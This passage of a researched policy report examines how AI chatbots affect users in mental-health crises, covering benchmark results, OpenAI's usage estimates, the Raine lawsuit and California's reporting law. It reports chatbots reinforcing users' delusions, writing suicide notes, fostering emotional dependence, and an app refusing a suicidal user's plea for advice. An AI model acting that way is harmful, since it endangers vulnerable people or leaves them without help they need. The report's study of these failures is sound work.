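effect = change in the early group − change in the late group

Suppose conversations about suicide rose from 150 to 165 per 100,000 users in the early group, and from 150 to 160 in the late group. The late group's rise of 10 might be due to the season or a news story, which would affect both groups. The new model would account for the other five in the early group's rise of 15. A company that staggers its releases for commercial reasons could do this analysis without exposing anyone to extra risk, but it would be wrong to release a model suspected of being dangerous just to see what happened.

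The method would compare one model with another, not with having no chatbot. Researchers would also need to know what happened outside the chat, because a kinder model might lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts without making any more people suicidal. But a company generally doesn't know which of its users have died. Even with that information, a small increase would be hard to detect in a month. Suppose each group had 100 million users. If the new model made no difference, about 750 people in each group would die by suicide in a month. A 5% increase would add only about 38 deaths, and chance alone could produce a gap twice that size. Over a year, with about 9,000 deaths expected in each group, chance would usually keep the gap below about 260, so a 5% increase, or 450 extra deaths, would probably stand out.

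Health records could supply this information. Denmark, for example, keeps national registers of hospital treatment and deaths. With users' permission, researchers could link such records to the dates and lengths of chatbot sessions, then check whether the same person was more likely to go into hospital after weeks of heavy use than after weeks of light use. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as family history. It would not remove the effect of early mania, so the researchers would also need to know when the person's sleep and behaviour began to change. People who believe somebody is spying on them are also unlikely to give permission.

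Withdrawal trials are easier to justify because they remove a suspected danger instead of adding one. Researchers could adapt the method of Zhao and colleagues for heavy chatbot users recovering from a first psychotic episode. Half would stop using chatbots for a few months, and clinicians would assess everyone's delusions without knowing who had stopped. Relapse is far more common in these patients than a first psychosis in the general public, so a trial with hundreds of people might be large enough.

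Such a trial would have to account for the distress that stopping could itself cause. The scoping review describes interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. If patients felt worse in the first week without a chatbot, it might have been helping them, or they might miss it. The researchers would have to follow them long enough to find out which.

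## Whether newer models have reduced the risk

Many of the worst documented cases involve GPT-4o or other models that companies have since replaced in their apps. If the newer models respond well to users in crisis, a reporting law would address a problem that has largely gone away. But most of the evidence for improvement comes from tests, which may not reflect how a chatbot responds to real users.

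### How a simulated-user test works

To test how chatbots would respond to someone like Ruth, a researcher first writes a persona of a 24-year-old with insomnia who thinks her colleagues are reading her messages and who mentions suicide only late in the conversation. A language model uses this persona to write Ruth's side of the conversation, which runs for a set number of turns, and the chatbot being tested replies to each message. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and answers a list of questions, such as whether the chatbot agreed that the colleagues were spying. Clinicians grade some of the transcripts so that the researcher can check the judge's answers against theirs.

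*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 125 configurations, using 200 written personas, most of them at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Each conversation ran for up to 20 turns. An older OpenAI model judged the conversations, and six clinicians rated 151 of the transcripts. The judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. This comparison favours the judge, because a consensus evens out individual errors and is easier to match than one clinician's opinion. Agreement was lowest on the severity of suicide risk, at 66% between clinicians and 78% between the judge and the consensus.

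It is harder to check whether the simulated users are realistic. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated users' wording with 50 real conversations and found substantial overlap. But those conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covered only the personas who were not in danger and can't show whether a simulated person in crisis writes like a real one.

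### Transluce's comparison of old and new models

The largest independent test so far comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and generated more than 50,000 conversations, an average of about 650 per variant.

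Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are more exploratory, and Transluce noticed some of them only during the study.

The newest models did far better than the old ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often directed users to human help. Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so the improvement can't be due to a different mix of people, which could explain a difference between real conversations from 2024 and 2026.

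The range of 2–36% is wide, however, and a person using the worst of the new models would still face a considerable risk of having a delusion confirmed, although these percentages describe hard test cases and not typical users. The older models are no longer available in the consumer apps, so Transluce tested them through the interface that companies sell to software developers. The apps may have had safeguards that made those models behave differently, so the improvement for ordinary users could be smaller or larger.

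Many of the remaining failures occurred when the chatbot treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and some helped write farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful content increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support and then write the note. Older models more often supplied the harmful content alone. The newer replies are better, but a test that checked only for a crisis-line number would miss the harmful content in them.

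Creative writing is a difficult case because refusing all fiction about suicide would also deny help to people who write about it for ordinary reasons. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend had shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing. The story included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. Even someone who knew the friend might have struggled to tell whether it was only a story.

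Transluce relied on AI companies for some of its data and access, which makes its independence harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats over a set period and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access so it could compare their apps with their developer interfaces. All three signed legal agreements with Transluce, which has published a template of the agreements and disclosed how the arrangements might affect its independence. It also released the transcripts, personas and grading rules so that others can check its judgments. But the companies gave Transluce access voluntarily, and a company that expected a bad result could refuse next time.

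### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI had reported a similar improvement ten months earlier. On 3 October 2025 it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) compared the update with the August version. The table shows how often each version's replies followed OpenAI's rules on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. The last column shows how clinicians rated the updated model against GPT-4o on a separate set of replies.

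| Subject of the conversation | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania or delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores for psychosis imply that non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost nine-tenths. The clinicians found a drop of about two-fifths. The two figures needn't match, because the clinicians used a different older model as the baseline and looked at different replies. Their result seems a better guide to what a doctor would notice, but they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

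The choice of test cases probably also made the improvement look larger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. Tests built this way include few of the new model's own mistakes. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, scores rose less, from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to grade it. Because the tests focused on difficult cases, the low August scores don't mean that GPT-5 mishandled three-quarters of real conversations about delusions, and OpenAI warned that the error rates were not representative of normal use.

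OpenAI's estimates from real traffic are more relevant to users. The company estimated that non-compliant replies had fallen by 65% in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. These figures depend on OpenAI's rules and its ability to identify the relevant conversations, and they measure replies rather than what happened to the people who received them.

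In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a public test that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as the work of more than 80 licensed mental health experts. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an AI-written Chinese news brief, reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 grading criteria. That would be about four criteria per conversation, so graders could look for different things when a teenager is stressed about exams than when an adult is in danger.

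Anyone can use MentalHealthBench to check OpenAI's claims or test a competitor's model. OpenAI has since included it in its safety documentation for new models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists it alongside separate tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

### Apps and developer interfaces

Most outside tests send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets other companies' software use it, rather than through the consumer app. The consumer app may add hidden instructions, filters and crisis messages. Small companion apps and tutoring services often run on a large company's model through its API, so their users may have only the safeguards that the small developer has added.

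In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues sent 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each through the app and 100 times each through the API, and recorded whether each reply answered the question directly (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). For the six questions that clinicians had previously rated most dangerous to answer directly, the chatbots gave direct answers in 24.8% of API replies and 4.6% of app replies.

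Those averages conceal large differences between companies, which appear when the results for the six questions are added up by chatbot.

| Chatbot | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers in the app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama (Meta) | 16.7% | 0.2% |

Claude, Grok and Llama were much more cautious in their apps. Gemini was about the same in both, and ChatGPT was slightly less cautious in its app. Nearly all the direct answers were given to three questions that asked for a technical fact. The chatbots almost always declined the other three, which asked openly for help with an attempt. This resembles Transluce's finding that models are most likely to fail when a request looks like an ordinary task.

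Transluce, by contrast, found that apart from banners showing crisis resources, the consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the same models through the API. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Transluce had special access for this comparison only from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for two of those three, Cantor and colleagues also found no safety advantage in the app. The studies disagree mainly over Claude. Cantor and colleagues asked single questions, whereas Transluce held whole conversations, and a filter may catch one alarming question more easily than a conversation that gradually becomes alarming.

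A direct answer is sometimes the better response. When a user wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok's app did not answer directly in any of 100 attempts, while the same company's model answered directly every time through the API. Judged by how rarely it answers directly, the app looks safer, but a person in that position needs an answer. Cantor and colleagues acknowledge that refusing can do harm and that their measure doesn't capture how dangerous each reply was.

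Regulators can learn little from an app's good score about other products built on the same model. GPT-4o, for example, is gone from ChatGPT but was still available to developers when Transluce ran its tests, so a companion app could offer its users one of the models that performed worst. Small developers can do something about this if they know the problem exists, since Vowels and colleagues found that instructions to behave more like a therapist improved some of the weaker models.

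Outsiders also struggle to tell why an app and an API differ. Anthropic and xAI publish the hidden instructions they give their consumer chatbots, while Cantor and colleagues report that OpenAI and Meta do not. Companies can also change an app without announcing it. Cantor and colleagues suggest that each company give researchers a stable connection for testing the consumer version itself.

### Why tests disagree

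The leading models look almost perfect in some tests and mediocre in others. In K-Bench, GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 98.96 out of 100, and even the lowest-scoring configuration got 81. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which graded 20 models on 610 mental health conversations drawn from an earlier OpenAI test, found the leading models statistically tied. But *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, found that ten models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. That test covers learning and decision-making as well as emotional support, so a model could lose marks for doing a student's homework.

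One reason for caution about the high scores is that test conversations can be much shorter than real ones. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, counting both sides. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged 82 messages per conversation and had about 250 conversations each. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but the results it showed were for users asking for self-harm instructions, not for users whose false beliefs grew over weeks. Vowels and colleagues report that SIM-VAIL, another simulated-user test, stops after ten turns or as soon as the chatbot fails. It therefore can't show whether a chatbot would recover from its mistake, which Mehta and colleagues consider essential.

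Researchers often remove memory as well. Cantor and colleagues switched it off wherever they could, so that one attempt would not influence the next. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, sent five models 2,046 messages, each without any earlier conversation. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the feature that could carry Ruth's suspicions into a new chat.

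Chatbots also recognise explicit statements of risk more reliably than hints. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that some models very rarely gave harmful replies, but that all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk badly. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10–15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. A model can express concern and recommend a helpline without asking the questions that would reveal how much danger the person is in. In K-Bench, the average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, on which one configuration scored only 22.1.

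The people who write the grading rules decide how much such an omission matters. One Google model ranked 91st in K-Bench overall but 41st when Vowels and colleagues counted only its handling of risk. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that their rankings changed with the weight they gave each behaviour. A developer can pick the test, or the part of a test, that makes its product look best. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk weeks after Transluce reported large improvements. Both could be right, because they tested different products against different standards.

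Publishing a test also lets developers train a model to pass it, and anyone can inspect Transluce's material or MentalHealthBench. Vowels and colleagues keep their operational prompts and transcripts secret to prevent this, so outsiders have to trust them more. Two of them were at the company Kivira Health, and one has since moved to OpenAI.

### From a good score to fewer people harmed

The number of people a chatbot harms depends on three quantities:

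people harmed = people in a risky conversation × share who get a bad reply × share of those whom the bad reply harms

Tests estimate only the rate of bad replies in risky conversations, and they use invented users. The number of risky conversations has probably grown, since ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about half between October 2025 and November 2026. If risky conversations also rose by half, a fall in the rate of bad replies from 69% to 36% would reduce the number of people receiving them by only 22%. A fall from 82% to 2% would reduce it by 96%. Transluce's ranges are consistent with either, so the reduction depends heavily on which model people use.

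Frequent use also makes a low failure rate less reassuring. Suppose Ruth has one conversation a night for six weeks, and each has a 2% chance of reinforcing her delusion, independently of the others. Her chance of at least one such conversation is:

1 − 0.98⁴² ≈ 0.57

At GPT-4o's rate, she would have had about 30 bad conversations. One is surely less dangerous than 30, so the improvement would still help her a great deal. But the calculation would be wrong if one bad conversation made the next more likely, as it might with a memory feature.

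A test of this size can't rule out suicide-related failures that are rare but still affect many people. If a model made no serious mistake in 650 conversations with suicidal users, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.46%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and a 0.46% failure rate would affect about 5,500 of them. The real rate is probably lower because Transluce chose hard cases, but the test alone can't establish that.

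The third quantity is the least certain. Nobody knows how often a bad reply changes what a person does, or whether a farewell note does less damage when it comes with a helpline number. Tests of crisis replies are also a poor measure of emotional dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer tone made people more attached over four weeks, but a judge reading any single conversation might have found nothing wrong.

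The improvement weakens part of the case for a mandate. Developers made their models much better at handling obvious crises while few laws required them to report anything, apparently under pressure from journalists, lawsuits and outside researchers. GPT-4o's behavior in 2025 is weak grounds for restricting today's best models. A legislator who wanted only to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide might reasonably settle for regular independent testing, which exposes far fewer private conversations than monitoring does.

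The case for reporting holds up better, because reporting is meant to find out what happens in real use. Models can also get worse, as GPT-4o did with its April 2025 update, and a smaller company than OpenAI might not notice such a mistake for months. Even the best independent test depended on monitoring, because Transluce made its simulated users more realistic with patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found by scanning their users' chats.

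## What companies know that outsiders do not

Transluce had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how people in distress talk to chatbots because it could not find out on its own. Anyone trying to reconstruct Ruth's six weeks would have a similar problem.

| Question about Ruth | What the company could look up | What an outsider could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did she and the chatbot write? | Every message, unless she had deleted the chat | Whatever she or her family chose to share |
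| Which model replied? | The version behind each reply | A guess from the date |
| Did the safety system notice? | The classifier's labels and any notes by staff | Nothing |
| How did her use change? | The time and length of every session | Her own recollection |
| Would another version have answered better? | Results from versions tried on other users | Results from simulated users |
| What happened to her afterwards? | Usually nothing | What her family and the hospital know |

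Some of these records contain judgments as well as raw data. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, software and trained reviewers look for possible signs of serious self-harm in teenagers' chats. *ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company also sorts accounts by age, using the age the user stated, an age check or a prediction. OpenAI could therefore compare flagged conversations across age groups and model versions, which nobody else can do.

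Company records have gaps too. A developer may know little about people who use its model through another company's app, and it learns nothing when someone downloads an open-weight model, whose files are public, and runs it on their own computer.

Outsiders rely on news stories, lawsuits, surveys and donated chat logs, which can mislead them about even how these conversations begin. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations in its collection that ended in delusion or psychosis had started with someone seeking therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who had been through such episodes, more than half had first used the chatbot for practical work. If that is typical, a company that monitored only conversations about mental health would miss how most cases start. But people who went to a chatbot for therapy may be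 less willing to send their chats to a campaign group. OpenAI could check the pattern against a far larger set of conversations.

Large public collections of chats exist, but few of the chats are from people in distress. According to the medical news service epocrates, researchers examined 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. Under a conservative definition, 0.21% (about 1,300) involved an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, though the share depended almost entirely on the definition used. People who let strangers read their chats are also probably more careful about what they confide.

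### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 post remains the best-known disclosure from a company's records. Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that the company had announced 800 million weekly users earlier that month, so the post's percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
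| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and used them to search its traffic. The post doesn't include the sample size or the error rate. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in method can alter the results considerably, and that a system sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag some harmless ones. The true numbers could be well above or below the estimates.

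The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. If the estimates are right, between 1.2 million and 3 million people showed at least one of the signs in a typical week. The yearly total is much less certain. For psychosis or mania, it could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if each week's 560,000 were different people. OpenAI can follow accounts over time, so it could work out where in that range the total falls.

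The message figures suggest that most of these people showed signs only briefly. A working paper by OpenAI's economists and a Harvard colleague, covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT*, put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or roughly 26 messages each. At that rate, the average person with signs of psychosis or mania sent between two and six messages a week that showed them. Either people in the state of the man who sent more than 1,400 messages in two days are rare exceptions, or the software recognised only a small part of what such people wrote.

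These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. They would include a man with bipolar disorder who writes to it during a manic episode and whom it persuades to call his doctor, just as they would include Ruth. They might not have included Ruth in her first few weeks, when she was mostly complaining about insomnia and her colleagues. The suicide figure is also not surprisingly high. In the US government's national survey on drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults say they made a suicide plan in the past year, so among hundreds of millions of users, many would show signs of planning in any given week whatever the chatbot did.

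The attachment figure comes closest to measuring harm, because OpenAI's definition includes attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It is also the hardest to reconcile with what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in 2025 he called "emotional overreliance" a "really common thing" with young people, but the figure is only 0.15% of users. Altman may have meant a milder kind of reliance, and young people may be much more prone to it than the average user. A breakdown by age would help settle this, but the October post didn't include one.

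Readers can also misunderstand figures that a company releases with so little context. The outlet Briefly wrote that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure evidently comes from the updated model's 91% score on OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, which covered more than referrals to helplines. Nobody outside the company knows the failure rate in real conversations.

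OpenAI does not appear to have updated the three estimates since. ChatGPT now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so the same percentages would mean 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million in each of the other groups. But the percentages may have changed with the models and the people who use them. In the October post, OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests measure the chatbot's replies, so they can't show how many users are in trouble.

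### What other companies have released

Google and Meta do not appear to have published anything comparable. Mills Rodrigo reports that Google claims more than 750 million active users for Gemini. If those users resembled ChatGPT's users in 2025, more than a million would show signs of suicidal planning in a week, but the two groups may be entirely different. Someone who uses Gemini to summarise a document at work is probably less likely to confide in it. A companion app could have a much higher rate than ChatGPT, since people use it to talk about themselves.

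Anthropic has released more. Early in 2026 its researchers published an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations and estimated that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed an unfounded belief. This estimate reflects the chatbot's own contribution more directly than OpenAI's estimates do. But an AI model judged the potential for harm from the text alone, and the researchers did not know what happened to the users. The result can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, which is a share of users rather than conversations.

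In a pilot that Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes, Anthropic also let research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each submit questions about a sample of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic's software analysed the conversations inside the company's own systems and gave the researchers only aggregate findings. This method protects users' privacy fairly well and lets researchers ask about things a company might prefer not to study. But a sample of that size is small for studying rare crises. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 25 times, which is enough to show that it exists but too few to compare age groups or models reliably.

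Transluce's public dataset, MHUsage, describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health without reproducing their conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the data for Transluce, and MHUsage is the only one of these releases that covers two competing companies. Google appears to have supplied no data on its users, so the dataset does not cover Gemini.

MHUsage is more useful for designing tests than for counting harm. A description of how people in distress write can make a simulation of Ruth more convincing, but it can't show whether she went to hospital.

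### OpenAI's report on teenagers

On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). They took a break or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared.

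The average is reassuring about most teenagers but of little use for understanding those most at risk. If 98 out of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the other two used it for more than four hours, the average would still be 15 minutes. Independent data suggests that use is very uneven. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports on a study that used a parental-monitoring app to record children's use of generative AI. Among users, the mean was 2.37 minutes a day and the median 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, so a minority accounted for most of the time. The study's users included preteens and younger children, who probably use generative AI less than the teenagers in OpenAI's figures.

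The 2% is hard to interpret because Geo News doesn't report how many teenagers use ChatGPT or over what period OpenAI counted. For every 10 million teenage users, it could mean that up to 200,000 had a session of more than three hours. That would be alarming on an ordinary day, but much less so if the figure includes everyone who has ever had such a session, perhaps before an exam.

The result for break reminders is even weaker. Many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway, especially long ones late at night. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from randomly chosen conversations and comparing them with the rest. It may well have done so, since companies often test new features that way, but the coverage mentions no comparison.

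The figures OpenAI reported do not cover distress, although the company had measured it among users in general a year earlier. It published the figures in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, which also announced a planner for college applications. An earlier post, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), had a similar emphasis, stating that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That share would include a boy who asks one question about algebra and spends every night telling the chatbot that he has no friends.

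Surveys cover some of what OpenAI left out. In Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, 51% of American teenagers who used chatbots daily reported having real emotional conversations with one. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* cites a Pew survey finding that 4% of American teenagers use chatbots "almost constantly". But teenagers may misremember their use or understand "emotional" differently, and a survey can't show how the chatbot replied.

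On the day OpenAI released its figures, Common Sense Media published the tests that led it to rate ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the group's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts they had linked to parent accounts, and that no parent account received an alert. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were working. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

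OpenAI could resolve much of this argument by checking when each test account became active and how its classifier labeled each message. The public can't tell whether the alerts failed or the testers were too quick. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had already listed the missing information: how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send one, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. OpenAI could provide the first two from its records without quoting any conversations. The last two would take more work, because it would have to search for mistakes its system didn't detect.

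### What lawsuits bring out

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their case shows how much one user's records may contain. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The family also claims that OpenAI "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before his death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

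*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. In its answer, filed in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated its terms by getting around its safeguards, and that it had not caused his death. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

Both accounts' numbers could be right. The chatbot could have recommended help 100 times while the company's software flagged hundreds of messages that no person ever read. If the family's figures are right, the company's records tracked the boy's worsening state week by week, and his parents saw none of this until after he died. The figures don't establish whether anyone at OpenAI saw the flags at the time. That matters for a monitoring law because a company that has no classifier needs a different rule from one that has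 a classifier and ignores it.

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, points out that the public knows about these conversations only because the family went looking for them and sued. It is surely right to argue that nobody should rely on lawsuits for this kind of data. Lawsuits tend to reveal the worst cases, and only those in which relatives can open the account, find a lawyer and bear having the details made public. Ruth survived and her family may never see her chats, so no court is likely to hear about her. Even when a case goes ahead, most of the evidence can stay hidden. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts of Adam's chats under seal, which protects his privacy but prevents outsiders from checking either side's account.

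Courts can nonetheless order companies to disclose far more conversations than researchers can get. The main study of delusional conversations had logs from 19 people. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds. The publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and the rules of the case restrict what they can do with the chats.

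### The multistate subpoena

State governments can demand records without waiting for a family to sue. In June 2026, several states investigating the safety of OpenAI's users sent the company a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that the company promised to respond "constructively" and said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously.

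A subpoena could obtain records that no company has volunteered, such as internal research, experimental results and staff messages about whether to release a model. The attorneys general can also request the same records over several years, which would show whether the October 2025 estimates fit what else the company knew. But investigators usually keep such material confidential unless they sue or settle. They are also looking for violations of the law, so they might learn a lot about one decision at OpenAI and never ask how often ChatGPT users become manic. A subpoena to OpenAI also wouldn't cover Google, Meta or the small companion apps.

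### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Privacy is the best reason to withhold conversations, since a transcript can identify its author even without a name. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. But privacy is a poor reason to withhold totals. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates identified no one, and neither would the average delay before a parent receives an alert. Only totals for very small groups, such as a single death in one town, could identify someone, and a company can combine those groups with others before publishing.

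The threat of lawsuits probably explains more of the silence. Geo News reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion, and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, to settle claims that it had designed them to addict children. A lawyer at a chatbot company could reasonably worry that any internal count of users in crisis will end up in front of a jury. But the public has most reason to know about the harms a company might have to pay for. Lawmakers could bar the use of reports to regulators as evidence of fault. Companies would then report more freely, but families might lose their best evidence.

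Companies also have commercial reasons not to disclose what they know. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the subpoena arrived, and investors would not welcome evidence that its product makes people ill. Disclosure also brings bad publicity. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* is a fair summary of what OpenAI volunteered, and Google has faced no such headline about Gemini because it gave reporters no number. The conversations themselves are also valuable, which is one reason it matters what happens to Character.AI's archive after the company's bankruptcy.

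A reporting rule that exempted all commercially sensitive information would exempt some of the best evidence on harm. For example, an experiment might show that a certain tone keeps people talking, which would be useful to a competitor, and that the same tone makes lonely users more dependent. To protect the commercial secrets that deserve it, a regulator could receive the results in confidence and publish only what they show about users' health.

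## What the law requires developers to report

Until 2025, chatbot companies in the United States had almost no legal duty to report harm, but they now have some. In 2026 state legislators introduced about 125 chatbot bills in 37 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and JCOTS counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Most of these laws govern what a chatbot shows its user. A few require the company to disclose a yearly count of crisis messages, and a new California law can require it to tell a parent that a child has come to harm. None appears to require the developer of a general-purpose chatbot to tell an authority that an adult user has died or become psychotic, though European law probably requires this of at least the largest developers.

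### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and several other states have modelled bills on it. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603*, each operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report with the number of crisis referrals its chatbot issued in the previous calendar year. The report must also describe the operator's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online.

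The report gives aggregate figures and counts referrals rather than people, so someone who mentions suicide on ten nights could add ten to the total. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of potential suicidal planning. If each had received one referral that week, the yearly count would have been about 62 million. The section doesn't specify whether operators should include users outside California, so one company might report its worldwide total and another only its California referrals. It also limits the report to the listed items, which don't include a denominator, such as the number of users, for calculating a rate.

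Operators must measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. Two companies with identical users could therefore report very different numbers.

It is also unclear which companies have to file. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)*, an analysis of a later bill, gives the existing definition of a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) argues that many general-purpose models meet this definition, because it depends on what the system can do and not on what it is for. That seems the better reading, since ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and some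 people use it for company. But a developer that disagreed would not file, and the public might first learn of the disagreement from a gap in the state's data.

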